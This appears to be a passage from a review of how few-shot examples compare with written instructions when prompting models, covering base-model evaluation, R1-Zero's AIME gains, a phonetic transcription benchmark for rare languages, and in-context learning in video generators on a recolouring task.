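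This is one company's choice, and developers have an interest in using the setting that suits their model. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI also advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models. Those prompts ask for reasoning that the model would do anyway, so the advice does not show whether plain question-and-answer examples help.

Examples remain standard for base models. Cheng and colleagues left base models out because they often repeated themselves or disregarded the instruction, a problem that demonstrations solve. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion weights to see whether adding artificial copying exercises to the pre-training text improved in-context learning. They ran standard benchmarks with three demonstrations by default, and a set of small tasks, such as capitalising a word, with ten. Few-shot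 prompting was a convenient way to get answers from a base model, but the few-shot score was also what they wanted to explain.

Testing a base model without examples can make it hard to tell how much later training adds. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but it started as a base model that had to answer in a set format from an instruction alone, a setting that suits base models poorly. Some of the 62-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer in that format. Testing the starting model with a few demonstrations as well would give a better estimate of how much the training improved its mathematics.

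### Rare languages

Instructions work for school mathematics because training text contains so much of it. *mPhonBench* (Keller and Glavaš, 2026) tested models on something much rarer in text, the sounds of 58 languages written in 19 scripts. A typical item gives a written word, such as the German "Schnee", and asks for its pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet, "ʃneː". Models did worse on languages that are rare in training data. A few solved examples partly closed this gap, but a general description of the language's sound system helped little.

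Examples therefore helped where a written explanation did not, the reverse of the result on GSM8K. This may be partly because the phonetic alphabet allows several ways of writing the same sound, and examples show which one the test expects. Some of the gain from examples in a rare language may therefore come from learning the notation rather than the language's sounds.

### Video models

Video generators have only recently been able to take several images and clips as input. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, tested two of them at Google DeepMind, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, without changing their weights. They made up one of the tasks so that it could not have been in the training data. The model had to recolour a picture by replacing each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, as follows:

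new red = 255 − blue, new green = green, new blue = (red + 128) mod 256.

A pixel with the values (200, 50, 30) becomes (225, 50, 72), because 328 wraps round to 72. Although the prompt always described the rule in words, Omni's output with no examples was usually further from the correct image than the unedited original was. The researchers tried 32 ways of arranging the material, such as separate files or tiles in one image. One example reduced the error in 31 of them, and four examples did better than one in 28. For recolouring video, four did better than one in only 20 of 32.

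An example that showed only a recoloured picture, without the original, helped almost as much as a complete pair. Nobody could work out the rule from the recoloured picture alone, so much of the gain from one example must come from seeing what the result should look like. The further gains from two, three or four examples are better evidence that models learn the rule, though Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that a fall in error as examples are added cannot prove this.

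The pattern held unevenly across eight more ordinary tasks. Examples helped a lot when the output followed a convention that is hard to put into words, such as which colours stand for which directions of a surface. They helped less on visual puzzles. On a suite of 50 reasoning tasks, the improvement with five examples was small enough to be due to chance. In a simulation of a rolling ball, the error was lowest with two or three examples and rose with more.

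One reason for such a rise in errors is that the models blended scenes from different examples. Another is that when the examples and the question share one picture of fixed size, each extra example leaves fewer pixels for the question. Hochlehnert and colleagues could not fully separate the two effects, so some of the rise may come from a blurrier question rather than from confusion between examples.
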